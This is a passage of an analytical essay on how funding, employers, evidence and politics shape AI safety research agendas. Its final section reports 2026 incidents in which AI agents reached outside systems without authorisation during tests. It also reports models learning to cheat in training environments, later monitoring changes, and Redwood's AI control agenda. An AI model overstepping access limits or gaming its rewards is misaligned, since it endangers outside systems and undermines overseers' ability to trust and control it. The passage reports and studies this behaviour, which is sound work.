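A better approach would be to follow individual researchers. As Strauss and colleagues note, researchers constantly move between universities and companies, and the databases behind these counts record their employers as well as their papers. If people kept their topics when they moved, that would suggest companies mainly select researchers who already share their interests. If they changed topics soon after moving, and changed back when they returned to a university, that would be strong evidence that employers influence what they study. Some would still have moved because their interests were already changing,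 so the most informative cases would be people who moved for reasons unrelated to their research, such as a partner's job.

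## What funding records show

Funding records show who paid for some of the research, how much they paid and when, which a list of papers does not. Funding also sometimes stops for reasons unrelated to the research. The records are therefore more useful than a count of papers for working out whether funding influenced which problems researchers chose.

### Who has paid

For years AI safety's one large donor was Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A dataset that one person compiled and posted on a forum in July 2026 puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety at $1.2 million in 2015, $43 million in 2017 and $82 million in 2021. The 2017 figure includes a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which accounts for most of that year's increase.

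The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $5 million in 2020 and $42 million in 2023. The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and collapsed that November. Governments began spending heavily in 2023. In the dataset, about $159 million comes from Britain's AI taskforce and the institute that grew out of it, $74 million from ARIA, another British agency, and $37 million from Canada's institute.

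Private giving rose very quickly in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or making grants, gives figures for other private funders. These are the six it expected to give the most in 2026, apart from Lightcone Commons, a new fund.

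| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are guesses. The bulletin's estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is twice the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of 2026. The $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving comes from its public list of grants and doesn't match the organisation's own total, probably because the two cover different categories. If the estimates are roughly right, Coefficient Giving's share of the six funders' giving will fall from about 75 percent to 57 percent, even though its giving will more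 than double.

Some of the new money comes from AI companies or from people who got rich at them. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announces the winners of an essay prize, quotes an estimate by Transformer that these pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time, about fifty times the total of all grants in the July dataset. But these are pledges, their value depends on a share price, and the founders may give much of the money to other causes.

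The field has had donors with a stake in AI companies since at least 2021, when Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round and Moskovitz took part in it. The proportion of such donors could rise. A researcher whose work might damage Anthropic's reputation has more reason to hesitate if most of the people who could fund her next project own shares in the company.

### What the records leave out

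The July dataset lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants worth about $764 million. The search covered the most recent years much more thoroughly than the early ones, which explains part of the apparent surge in activity since 2024. The $764 million also includes money that a government has announced for a programme but may not have spent yet.

The sorting by topic is rough. The dataset counts the whole announced budgets of Canada's and Australia's institutes as spending on evaluations, the tests for dangerous abilities, although the institutes also do other work. About $326 million, or 43 percent, falls under "field-building", which includes fellowships, funds that pass money on to others, and the British taskforce. That category is too broad to show much about whether money followed or led a particular topic.

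The dataset's largest omission is what companies spend on their own safety teams. Companies don't publish those budgets, and much of the cost is salaries and computing power that never appear as a grant. When OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023, for example, there was no dollar figure to enter in the dataset.

These gaps can reverse a conclusion. The author concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and the recorded grants support this. But the dataset records only about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone reports a total of $519 million for 2024 and 2025. If the dataset included all of that money, philanthropy would still be ahead, unless governments also spent far more than the dataset shows.

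Even one donor's spending in a single year is hard to determine. For 2024, the dataset counts about $28 million for technical safety, based on Open Philanthropy's list of grants, but notes that the organisation itself had given a figure of about $50 million. The donor's later figure, published under the name Coefficient Giving, is $168 million and includes security and field-building. A critic could honestly cite the largest figure to show that the field is rich, and a fundraiser could cite the smallest to show that it is poor.

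### Interpretability and the missing money

The dataset includes 69 interpretability papers from 2021, 81 from 2022, 125 from 2023, 257 from 2024 and 657 from 2025, found by searching for terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders". Yet it contains only $1.04 million of grants for the topic. If funders set the agenda, we would not expect so much growth with so little recorded funding.

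The recorded grants come to less than $900 for each of the 1,189 papers, which might cover a researcher's salary for a week. The rest of the money came from sources outside these grants, and those sources matter more than the recorded amount per paper.

Employers may have paid for the research. Anthropic funds its large interpretability team from its own budget, so the team's papers add to the paper count but not to the grant total. In that case, the comparison between papers and grants would be evidence that companies set the agenda, the opposite of what it seems to suggest.

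Alternatively, researchers may have followed their own interests. A doctoral student with a university stipend and a free model can write an interpretability paper without applying to any safety funder. The stipend pays for her time but doesn't require her to study interpretability rather than, say, translation. This explanation would count most against the claim that funders influence what gets studied.

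The third possibility is that grants paid for the work but are missing from the dataset or listed under another category. A fellowship whose members study interpretability counts as field-building, and a general grant to a research group may appear under another topic. The dataset also includes a $50 million investment in Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, but lists it separately from grants because investors expect a return.

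That one decision has a big effect. To compare topics, the author divided the number of papers on each by the number one would expect if every grant dollar produced the same number of papers as the field's average:

ratio = papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars for the topic)

For interpretability, the ratio is about 37. Counting the Goodfire investment would reduce it to about 0.8, making interpretability look slightly overfunded. It is unreasonable to expect a $50 million investment in a start-up to produce papers at the same rate as a university grant, but a ratio that changes this much when one investment is included isn't a good measure of the gap between funding and research.

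The growth in interpretability papers may not need a special explanation either. The author also counted all AI safety papers, including each only once, and found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. That is nearly an elevenfold increase, compared with about ninefold for interpretability. The two searches used different terms, so the comparison isn't precise, but interpretability seems to have grown roughly in line with AI safety research as a whole. It is then more useful to ask why the whole field grew so much, which grants for a single topic can't explain.

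Researchers could test the three explanations using the 657 papers from 2025, which list the authors' employers on their first pages and in many cases thank their funders. If most authors worked for AI companies, the first explanation would look most likely. If most were at universities and thanked no safety funder, the second would. If many papers thanked funders missing from the dataset, that would support the third.

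### How a funder steers

The simplest way for a funder to steer research is to list the topics it wants to support. In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a $40 million call for proposals in technical AI safety that listed 21 research areas. Researchers with a project near one of these areas could apply at once. Others had to change what they studied, or else keep their project and either describe it differently or not apply.

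Funders also choose people, and the topic may come later. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, a new nonprofit, $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. By 2023 Redwood had developed a research agenda called AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The July dataset lists these grants under AI control, so the money seems to have arrived before the papers. But Open Philanthropy backed a group whose judgement it trusted, and Redwood chose the agenda afterwards, so the grants can hardly have been meant to buy it.

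Coefficient Giving has become more active. It sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and it recently approved $160 million for one, Resolution, which will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. It has also encouraged existing grantees to propose larger plans, with more computing power and higher salaries. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. This kind of support doesn't require anyone to change topic, but it makes some groups much bigger than others, and the bigger groups then train and hire more newcomers.

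Few people make these choices. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, the organisation approved $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. The money was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Fast decisions let researchers start sooner but leave less time for somebody to object that the money would do more good elsewhere.

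Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Its head of AI safety grantmaking now expects it sooner than before, mainly because of rapid progress in what models can do, AI systems that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. This forecast is based on evidence, and it directly affects how much money the organisation gives and how quickly. But the organisation thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer. Someone who believes the forecast is wrong therefore has a good reason to criticise the speed of the spending, though not necessarily the choice of projects.

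Fellowships reach people before they have a speciality. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that one programme admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants and that more than 80 percent of its former scholars now work full-time in AI safety and security. These numbers don't show that the programme changed anyone's career, because such a selective programme can pick people who would have gone into the field anyway. It may have more influence on what scholars research, since they usually join a project that fits their mentor's interests.

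Prizes are cheap for funders because most entrants don't get paid. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI at 15 percent if human-level AI arrived by 2070. It offered larger prizes for larger changes in either direction.

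The Future Fund was giving money to organisations on the assumption that AI was dangerous, and it offered to reward someone for showing that it had been wasting that money. This is good evidence that funders don't only pay to hear their own beliefs repeated. The reward was also much larger than most academic prizes, so it could have attracted critics who had no other reason to write about the subject.

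But the prize also directed attention to the question that most interested the fund. A sociologist who might have written about how AI affects tenants or warehouse workers could instead compete for up to $1.5 million by estimating the probability of extinction. The top prizes rewarded changes in the fund's opinion, so an entry showing that 15 percent was about right could not win one, however careful it was. Entrants therefore had an incentive to defend extreme positions. FTX failed before the deadline, so how the prize would have worked in practice is unknown. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023.

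Anticipation is the hardest influence to trace. If a researcher expects a funder to dislike her idea and never applies, there is no rejected proposal to find. Anticipation can affect institutions too. Coefficient Giving is expanding the field now partly so that organisations will be ready to use the gifts expected from Anthropic's founders and staff, although it doesn't know how much will come or when. The essay competition was about how to manage a coming "torrent" of funding. Even if the money never arrives, expecting it will have influenced whom people hired and which organisations they started.

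Some of the competition's winners disagreed with the people who ran it. One prizewinning essay argued that forecasting had received a lot of support without proving useful. The organiser, who had co-founded a forecasting company, said he disagreed but would have considered the essay for a higher prize if it hadn't been so late. The prizes were small, but he had nothing to gain by saying this.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

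None of these examples shows how strongly researchers respond to money. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied scientists who could apply for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research in the United States. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets aside money for competitions on particular subjects, such as brain tumours in children. These competitions typically offered $2 million to $3 million.

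Myers compared the text of each competition's announcement with the scientists' earlier publications to measure how close their work already was. He then estimated how closeness and money affected the decision to apply. He had to allow for competition, because a large grant attracts rivals and each of them makes applying less worthwhile. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, sets out a simplified version of the model:

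chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected number of rivals

Here σ measures how much similarity attracts an applicant, φ how much money attracts her, and δ how much rivals deter her. If the number of rivals stays the same, a topic that is less similar by ΔS needs (σ ÷ φ) × ΔS more money to attract her equally. As an invented example, suppose a one-point drop in similarity lowers her chance of applying by 3 percentage points, and each extra $1 million raises it by 1 percentage point. It would then take an extra $3 million to offset the drop.

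Redirecting scientists is expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30 percent. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, illustrates a change of that size with a scientist who switches from developing a vaccine for one virus to developing one for another, using the same animals and the same approach. In the 2024 version, a 10 percent increase in expected funding makes up for only about a 1 percent loss of similarity.

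Scientists apply mostly for grants close to what they already do. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of one study, reports that scientists in the top 1 percent for similarity between their work and a grant's topic were far more likely to apply than those at the 80th percentile, with an effect about 100 times as large. When papers on a topic multiply after a funder announces money for it, many of their authors probably already worked close to the topic.

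Winning a grant affects what scientists publish. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the agency wanted. In 2019 he reported that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he answered "yes" to whether the changes last. The slides are later and summarise the published article, so they may replace the earlier finding, but he doesn't explain the difference in them.

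A change of topic can also make the research worse. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study which found that the further a paper was from its author's earlier work, the worse it did. The same was true when scientists switched to COVID-19 research. The effect was equally large for young and old scientists, so the cause was probably the difficulty of learning a new field rather than prejudice against outsiders. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) concludes that funders who want research on a topic should support people already working on it. Tsimerman's institute will have to overcome the difficulty of changing fields if its mathematicians are to do good safety research.

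AI safety researchers probably need less money to change topics than medical scientists do. They rarely have laboratories with animals and specialised equipment, and many are in their twenties and haven't chosen a speciality. For these younger researchers, a stipend and a mentor may be enough. If a change of topic took $4 million per researcher, the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts to imagine spending on a research area would attract two or three people. The surveyed researchers who named funding as a main obstacle also wanted to do more of something they already valued, and supporting that should take less money than persuading them to do something else.

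Myers's results therefore count against the strong claim that funders can get whatever research they pay for. They don't rule out a large influence on the agenda over time, because funders can decide which researchers get to stay in the field and expand their work, and can recruit newcomers, even if no established scientist changes topic.

### FTX as a natural experiment

If a funder disappeared for reasons unrelated to research, one could see which work depended on it. Something like this happened on 11 November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund collapsed. Researchers lost funding because of fraud at a company that most of them had nothing to do with, not because anyone had decided their projects were bad.

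The July dataset records $18.7 million that the fund gave to named AI safety projects between February and August 2022, and cites an estimate of about $32 million for AI safety in total. It also compares the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million that the fund had committed, and counts the difference as money that never arrived. This is misleading because the $160 million covered all the fund's causes, including pandemics. A study would have to establish early on how much money AI safety researchers were promised and never received.

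*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), a study of a different shock, suggests how to proceed. It examined American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before relations between the two countries worsened. These scientists found it harder to get funding afterwards and were more likely to change topic. Those who did change received slightly more total funding than those who didn't. The tensions may also have made some topics risky to work on, so lost funding may not explain every change. FTX's failure would be a cleaner case in this respect, since it didn't make any research topic more dangerous or less respectable.

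A researcher could compare how much the fund's grantees changed topics with how much similar people funded by others did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of grantees' papers on their original topics fell from 80 to 60 percent in the two years after the collapse, while the other group's share fell from 70 to 65 percent. The estimated effect of losing the money would be the difference between the two drops, 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. If both groups had dropped by 5 points, losing the money would seem to have had little effect on topics, though it might have affected how much people produced.

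This comparison requires a control group whose research topics would have changed in the same way as the grantees' if the grants had continued, and the timing makes such a group hard to find. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and many researchers began to work on language models. If the Future Fund had favoured people working on other topics, its grantees might have changed topic more than other researchers even if they had kept their grants.

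The best comparison may be between grantees the fund had paid in full by early November and those it had promised money that never came. If who got paid depended mainly on paperwork and the date of approval, the two groups should have been similar in other ways. But even the paid grantees had reason to worry, because the bankruptcy meant they might have to return the money.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through, so some of them lost their funding only briefly. If they kept their topics, this could mean that money didn't affect their choice or that another donor with similar priorities funded them. A study would need the FTX fund's full list of grants and payments, its rejected applications, later grants from other funders, and the researchers' papers and jobs for several years before and after the grants fell through. It would also have to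 include people who left the field, because a list of later papers would miss them.

The numbers may be too small for a firm answer. Redwood received $6.6 million, more than a third of the named money, so its outcome would affect any average weighted by dollars. Interviews could help with the remaining cases. The computer science professors who told Ahmed that they had used the fund's money to get out of teaching presumably returned to it later. If they also continued the same research, the grants gave them time but did not determine what they studied.

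### What company money does

Companies also fund outside research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10 percent of the papers acknowledged company funding, 51 percent acknowledged only public or nonprofit funding, and the rest acknowledged none. The share acknowledging company funding rose from about 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

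Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. Companies may improve research by supplying data and computing power. They may also choose well-known researchers whose papers would have been cited a lot anyway. Acknowledgements are an unreliable guide to employers, since people who work at Google, for example, may not list their salaries as funding. Some papers in the unfunded group may therefore have been supported by a rich company.

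The study's headline comparison is weaker evidence than these medians. According to its summary, 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding. These percentages match the result of dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index was 570 for company-funded papers, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each, and 893 for the others. A paper in the second group therefore needed over 300 more citations to count as high-impact.

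Gnewuch and Ruas also found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so funding accounts for a little under 2 percent of the variation, not the 13.3 percent they concluded.

Company-funded papers cited one another only 2 percentage points more than papers in general cited them. Papers with public funding and papers with no funding favoured their own groups even more, although the study's title refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded research. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, but only by about seven weeks. The papers they cited were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 years for research with other funding.

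The study provides little evidence on whether companies change what people choose to work on. Company-funded papers drew more on fields that need a lot of data and computing power, while other papers drew more on theory. Funding may have steered research towards what companies are good at, or people who needed computing power may have looked for a company to provide it. The study also covers AI research in general, so it can't show whether company grants have shaped AI safety.

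### The critics' own funders

Researchers who study how money influences AI research also depend on funders. Gnewuch and Ruas acknowledge support from the science ministry of the German state of Lower Saxony and the VW Foundation. Strauss and colleagues, who accused companies of neglecting the harms of AI in use and asked them to open their records, did their research for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies. AI ethics research also has ties to industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial links to a big technology company.

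None of this makes their findings wrong. The errors in the Big Tech study are visible in its own numbers and would be errors whoever had paid for it. But a critic who treats a grant from Coefficient Giving as a reason to doubt a paper on deceptive models should apply the same rule to papers that support the critic's side. A ministry may prefer research that justifies public spending on AI, and a campaign for disclosure would gain little from a study that finds companies already disclose enough.

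Disclosure helps readers check whether studies tend to favor their funders. If company-funded studies regularly reached more favorable conclusions about companies than publicly funded studies of the same question, that would be evidence of bias, as it has been in research on tobacco and medicines. Nobody can make that comparison in AI safety while some researchers leave out their funders. Ahmed's report of forum posts advising people not to mention their links to effective altruism suggests that some do.

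## Cases in which the research agenda changed

FTX's collapse hit many researchers at once, so someone could compare them with researchers it didn't affect. Most changes in a research agenda happen to one organisation or one field, with no similar group for comparison. Political scientists use process tracing to study single cases like these. They put the events in order, list the causes that might explain the outcome, and check how well each cause fits each step.

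The order of events alone can rule out some explanations. A grant made in 2022 can't explain a decision made in 2020. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of requirement a hoop test, because failing it rules an explanation out but passing it adds little support. Other evidence gives stronger support because it would be surprising to find if the explanation were false.

Suppose a laboratory dropped a topic, and failed experiments and a lost grant seem equally likely reasons. An investigator then finds a memo, written before the grant ended, describing the experiments as hopeless. Assume for illustration that she had a 60 percent chance of finding such a memo if the experiments were the reason and a 10 percent chance if the grant was. The memo is six times as likely under the first explanation, so the probability that the experiments were the reason rises from 50 to about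 86 percent.

The changes described below have four possible causes, which can operate together: new technical evidence (including failed experiments), money from donors and investors, employers' need for good products and reputations, and politics. Most of the records are the organisations' own accounts, and organisations would rather say that they learned something than that they ran out of money or gave in to pressure.

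### From theories of rational agents to language models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, studying questions such as how an idealised rational agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. By the end of 2021, many people in AI safety were instead experimenting on large language models. In 2024 MIRI announced that its priority was now policy.

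The usual explanation for the change is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. This was good evidence that human-level AI might be an enlarged version of an existing system. But Paul Christiano had already argued in 2016 for "prosaic" alignment, which means working on the assumption that people will build advanced AI with methods they already know. GPT-3 made that assumption much more plausible.

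MIRI's records don't fit the usual explanation well. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* shows that the institute was already starting new lines of research in 2017, with more engineering, while it continued its work on agent foundations. *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress on the new research, and the *December 2020 Newsletter* announced that MIRI was scaling it back. So MIRI was retreating from its newer, more practical programme, not from agent foundations. Two of the research results it found most interesting that year, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism, were abstract theory.

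Lack of money can't easily explain the retreat. In *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a forum post from the same time, MIRI called its funding situation good and said it would not run a fundraiser that winter. MIRI had no products to sell, and ChatGPT would not be released for another two years. The pandemic is another possible cause, since MIRI had moved most of its operations to rural areas in March, but MIRI described itself as largely happy with the new arrangements.

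The remaining explanation is technical disappointment. The same post quotes MIRI's director, Nate Soares, as saying that the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to continue. But MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of this research private, so outsiders can't check whether it failed or whether its leaders gave up too early.

MIRI's *2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) dates the cuts in its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and the start of its work on governance and public awareness to 2023. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute turned to policy because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. Between the research cuts and the turn to policy, ChatGPT had come out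 and policymakers had begun to discuss human extinction.

MIRI had no new source of money that would explain this turn. It had about two years of reserves and didn't know how many of its former donors would pay for communications, although it thought the simpler message might be easier to fund. Most likely, MIRI looked for other work because its research had failed, and a political opening led it to choose communications. The dates support both parts of this explanation, so it is fairly secure, at least for MIRI.

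The rest of the field's move to language models is harder to explain. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Redwood Research received its first large grant from Open Philanthropy. Both organisations hired people to work with neural networks. These jobs and grants came after GPT-3. This timing suggests that technical evidence set the direction, and that employers and donors then made the change bigger and faster. But Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, so it was funding safety research at a company that trained large networks well before GPT-3 strengthened the evidence.

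Most of the theorists kept their approach, and Silva and Oduro counted at least as many papers on agent foundations in 2025 as in 2020. The field changed mainly because hundreds of newcomers took up the other approach. Technical evidence is still the best explanation for the change of direction, but confidence in that explanation is only moderate, because newcomers in 2021 encountered the evidence and the job offers at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

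### How a safety method became a commercial one

RLHF began with people worried about future AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give a machine a goal that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. The robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

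OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In its InstructGPT experiments, published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company could therefore get a more useful product from a model less than a hundredth of the size. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

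The July 2026 dataset has 25 papers on RLHF from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, a 71-fold increase, compared with about elevenfold for AI safety papers as a whole. But the figures come from keyword searches, and "RLHF" became the usual name only around 2022. The searches may have missed earlier papers about "reward modelling" or "learning from preferences", which would make the growth look faster than it was. The 2025 figure probably includes many papers by researchers who wanted chatbots to write better code and had no interest in safety. The counts therefore measure how far the method spread, but are weak evidence of how much safety research used it.

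The researchers' own beliefs about future AI explain how this research began better than any of the four candidate causes. Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI only about three months before the 2017 paper appeared, and some of the researchers worked at DeepMind. Governments weren't asking for this research, and neither company had a chatbot to improve. The researchers' employers had to tolerate the project but had no obvious commercial reason to demand it.

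Commercial reasons for RLHF appeared later. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another safety idea at OpenAI, debate between AI systems. It came from some of the same people as RLHF and from much the same worry. But unlike RLHF, debate didn't improve products right away, and it never became a standard part of commercial training.

RLHF was also easier to get working, so the comparison can't fully separate technical success from profit. Both were probably necessary. The InstructGPT results gave companies something to adopt, but the method might have remained one of several promising safety techniques if it hadn't attracted customers. Employers' needs still best explain the scale of the growth, because grants were too small to pay for it and political interest in AI came mostly after ChatGPT.

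The case also shows why it can be hard to tell whether a safety agenda has succeeded. Companies now use RLHF on systems with hundreds of millions of users, a scale its inventors could hardly have reached through grants. But the inventors wanted a method for systems whose work people couldn't easily judge, and a company that trains a model on people's approval can stop once its customers are satisfied.

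### The institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it a wide remit that included the misuse of AI, its effects on society, and loss of control over advanced systems. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

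The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidance for safe AI. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to help American companies innovate, test their systems for threats to national security, assess foreign AI, and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

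Politics explains the names better than anything else. Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February 2025 his vice president, J.D. Vance, attacked excessive regulation at a summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration. Kyle announced the new British name three days after the summit ended. No technical result from those months would have given both governments a reason to drop the same word. Employers' needs aren't really a separate explanation here, since the government is the scientists' employer.

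The published work of the US and UK institutes changed less than their new names suggest. In late 2024 they jointly tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Under their new names they kept testing for such dangers, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes both institutes attacking the company's safeguards to find weaknesses.

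In Britain, research on loss of control and at least some of AI's effects on society also continued, though it has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. Two months after the change, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its researchers also took part in a study, with about 77,000 participants, of how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

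The American institute's work changed more. In 2024 it drafted guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of their models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American models on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. DeepSeek's sudden success that January gave CAISI a technical reason to examine its models, but the decision to compare them with American ones fits Lutnick's instructions better.

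Politics almost certainly led both institutes to change their names and the British one to exclude bias from its work. Its effect on their research was probably larger in the United States, but is less certain because some projects published after the changes must have started before them, and both institutes do confidential work for companies and governments that a comparison of publications can't include. Counting only papers with "safety" in the title or the author's affiliation would wrongly suggest that the research had collapsed.

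### The response to the 2026 incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. Both companies then announced new priorities. The dates of the main steps come mostly from the companies' own posts, chiefly Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

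| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic undoes three days of a model's training after signs that it is learning to cheat |
| April 2026 | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month and begins a company-wide security drive |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose incidents |
| August 2026 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, and Anthropic reports pauses and new rules for outside testers |
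| September 2026 | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases |
| November 2026 | OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and cut its training systems off from the internet |

Some changes that look like responses to incidents were already under way. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of 150 engineers to security as part of the company's reaction. Anthropic dates the security drive to early April, before it knew of any incident, and says that most teams had met their targets by early summer. The company wrote this after the incidents, when it had reason to show that it had been careful all along. Still, if the dates are right, the incidents can't have caused the transfer.

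Anthropic's reasons for the April freeze were technical and organisational. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for repair. In its Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period to 15 July. Concern may therefore have been growing before the company discovered what had happened, although it had time to revise the report afterwards.

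The incidents changed how Anthropic and OpenAI test and monitor their models. Anthropic had monitored its internal coding agents, but for tests it mostly checked samples of the records afterward, and tests run by outside partners were its weakest point. It now asks partners to isolate their tests from the internet by default, tell the model what is off limits and watch it in real time. OpenAI had monitored only some of its training and testing with tools, and it extended monitoring to all such work for its more capable models. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

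Most of these changes are in engineering. The clearest change in research is in how Anthropic explained the incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later reran its models from various points in the records and altered the evidence they saw. One model continued even when the evidence that the systems were real was much clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

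Anthropic appears to have learned from the evidence, because it replaced a flattering explanation with an unflattering one. If it had only wanted to protect its reputation, it could have kept blaming the test set-up. To test whether cheating in training might have contributed, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model was far more willing to break rules and attack other systems than it had been before. This shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in the actual incidents. When Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its real training, it found no single cause.

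OpenAI's plan for safety cases adopts an older idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for both the development and the release of advanced AI almost two years before OpenAI published its guidelines. Anthropic had also sketched some, using a definition from what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The incidents therefore probably made OpenAI more willing to adopt safety cases, but they weren't the source of the idea.

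The guidelines would also change incentives inside the company. The Chinese journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another staff member must write a dissenting report on each safety case, any one of the senior leaders who review it can stop the training, and safety counts in performance reviews. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines covered only one kind of training, not the use of finished models. By November the company was reporting safety reviews at every stage from training to release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict these reviews are.

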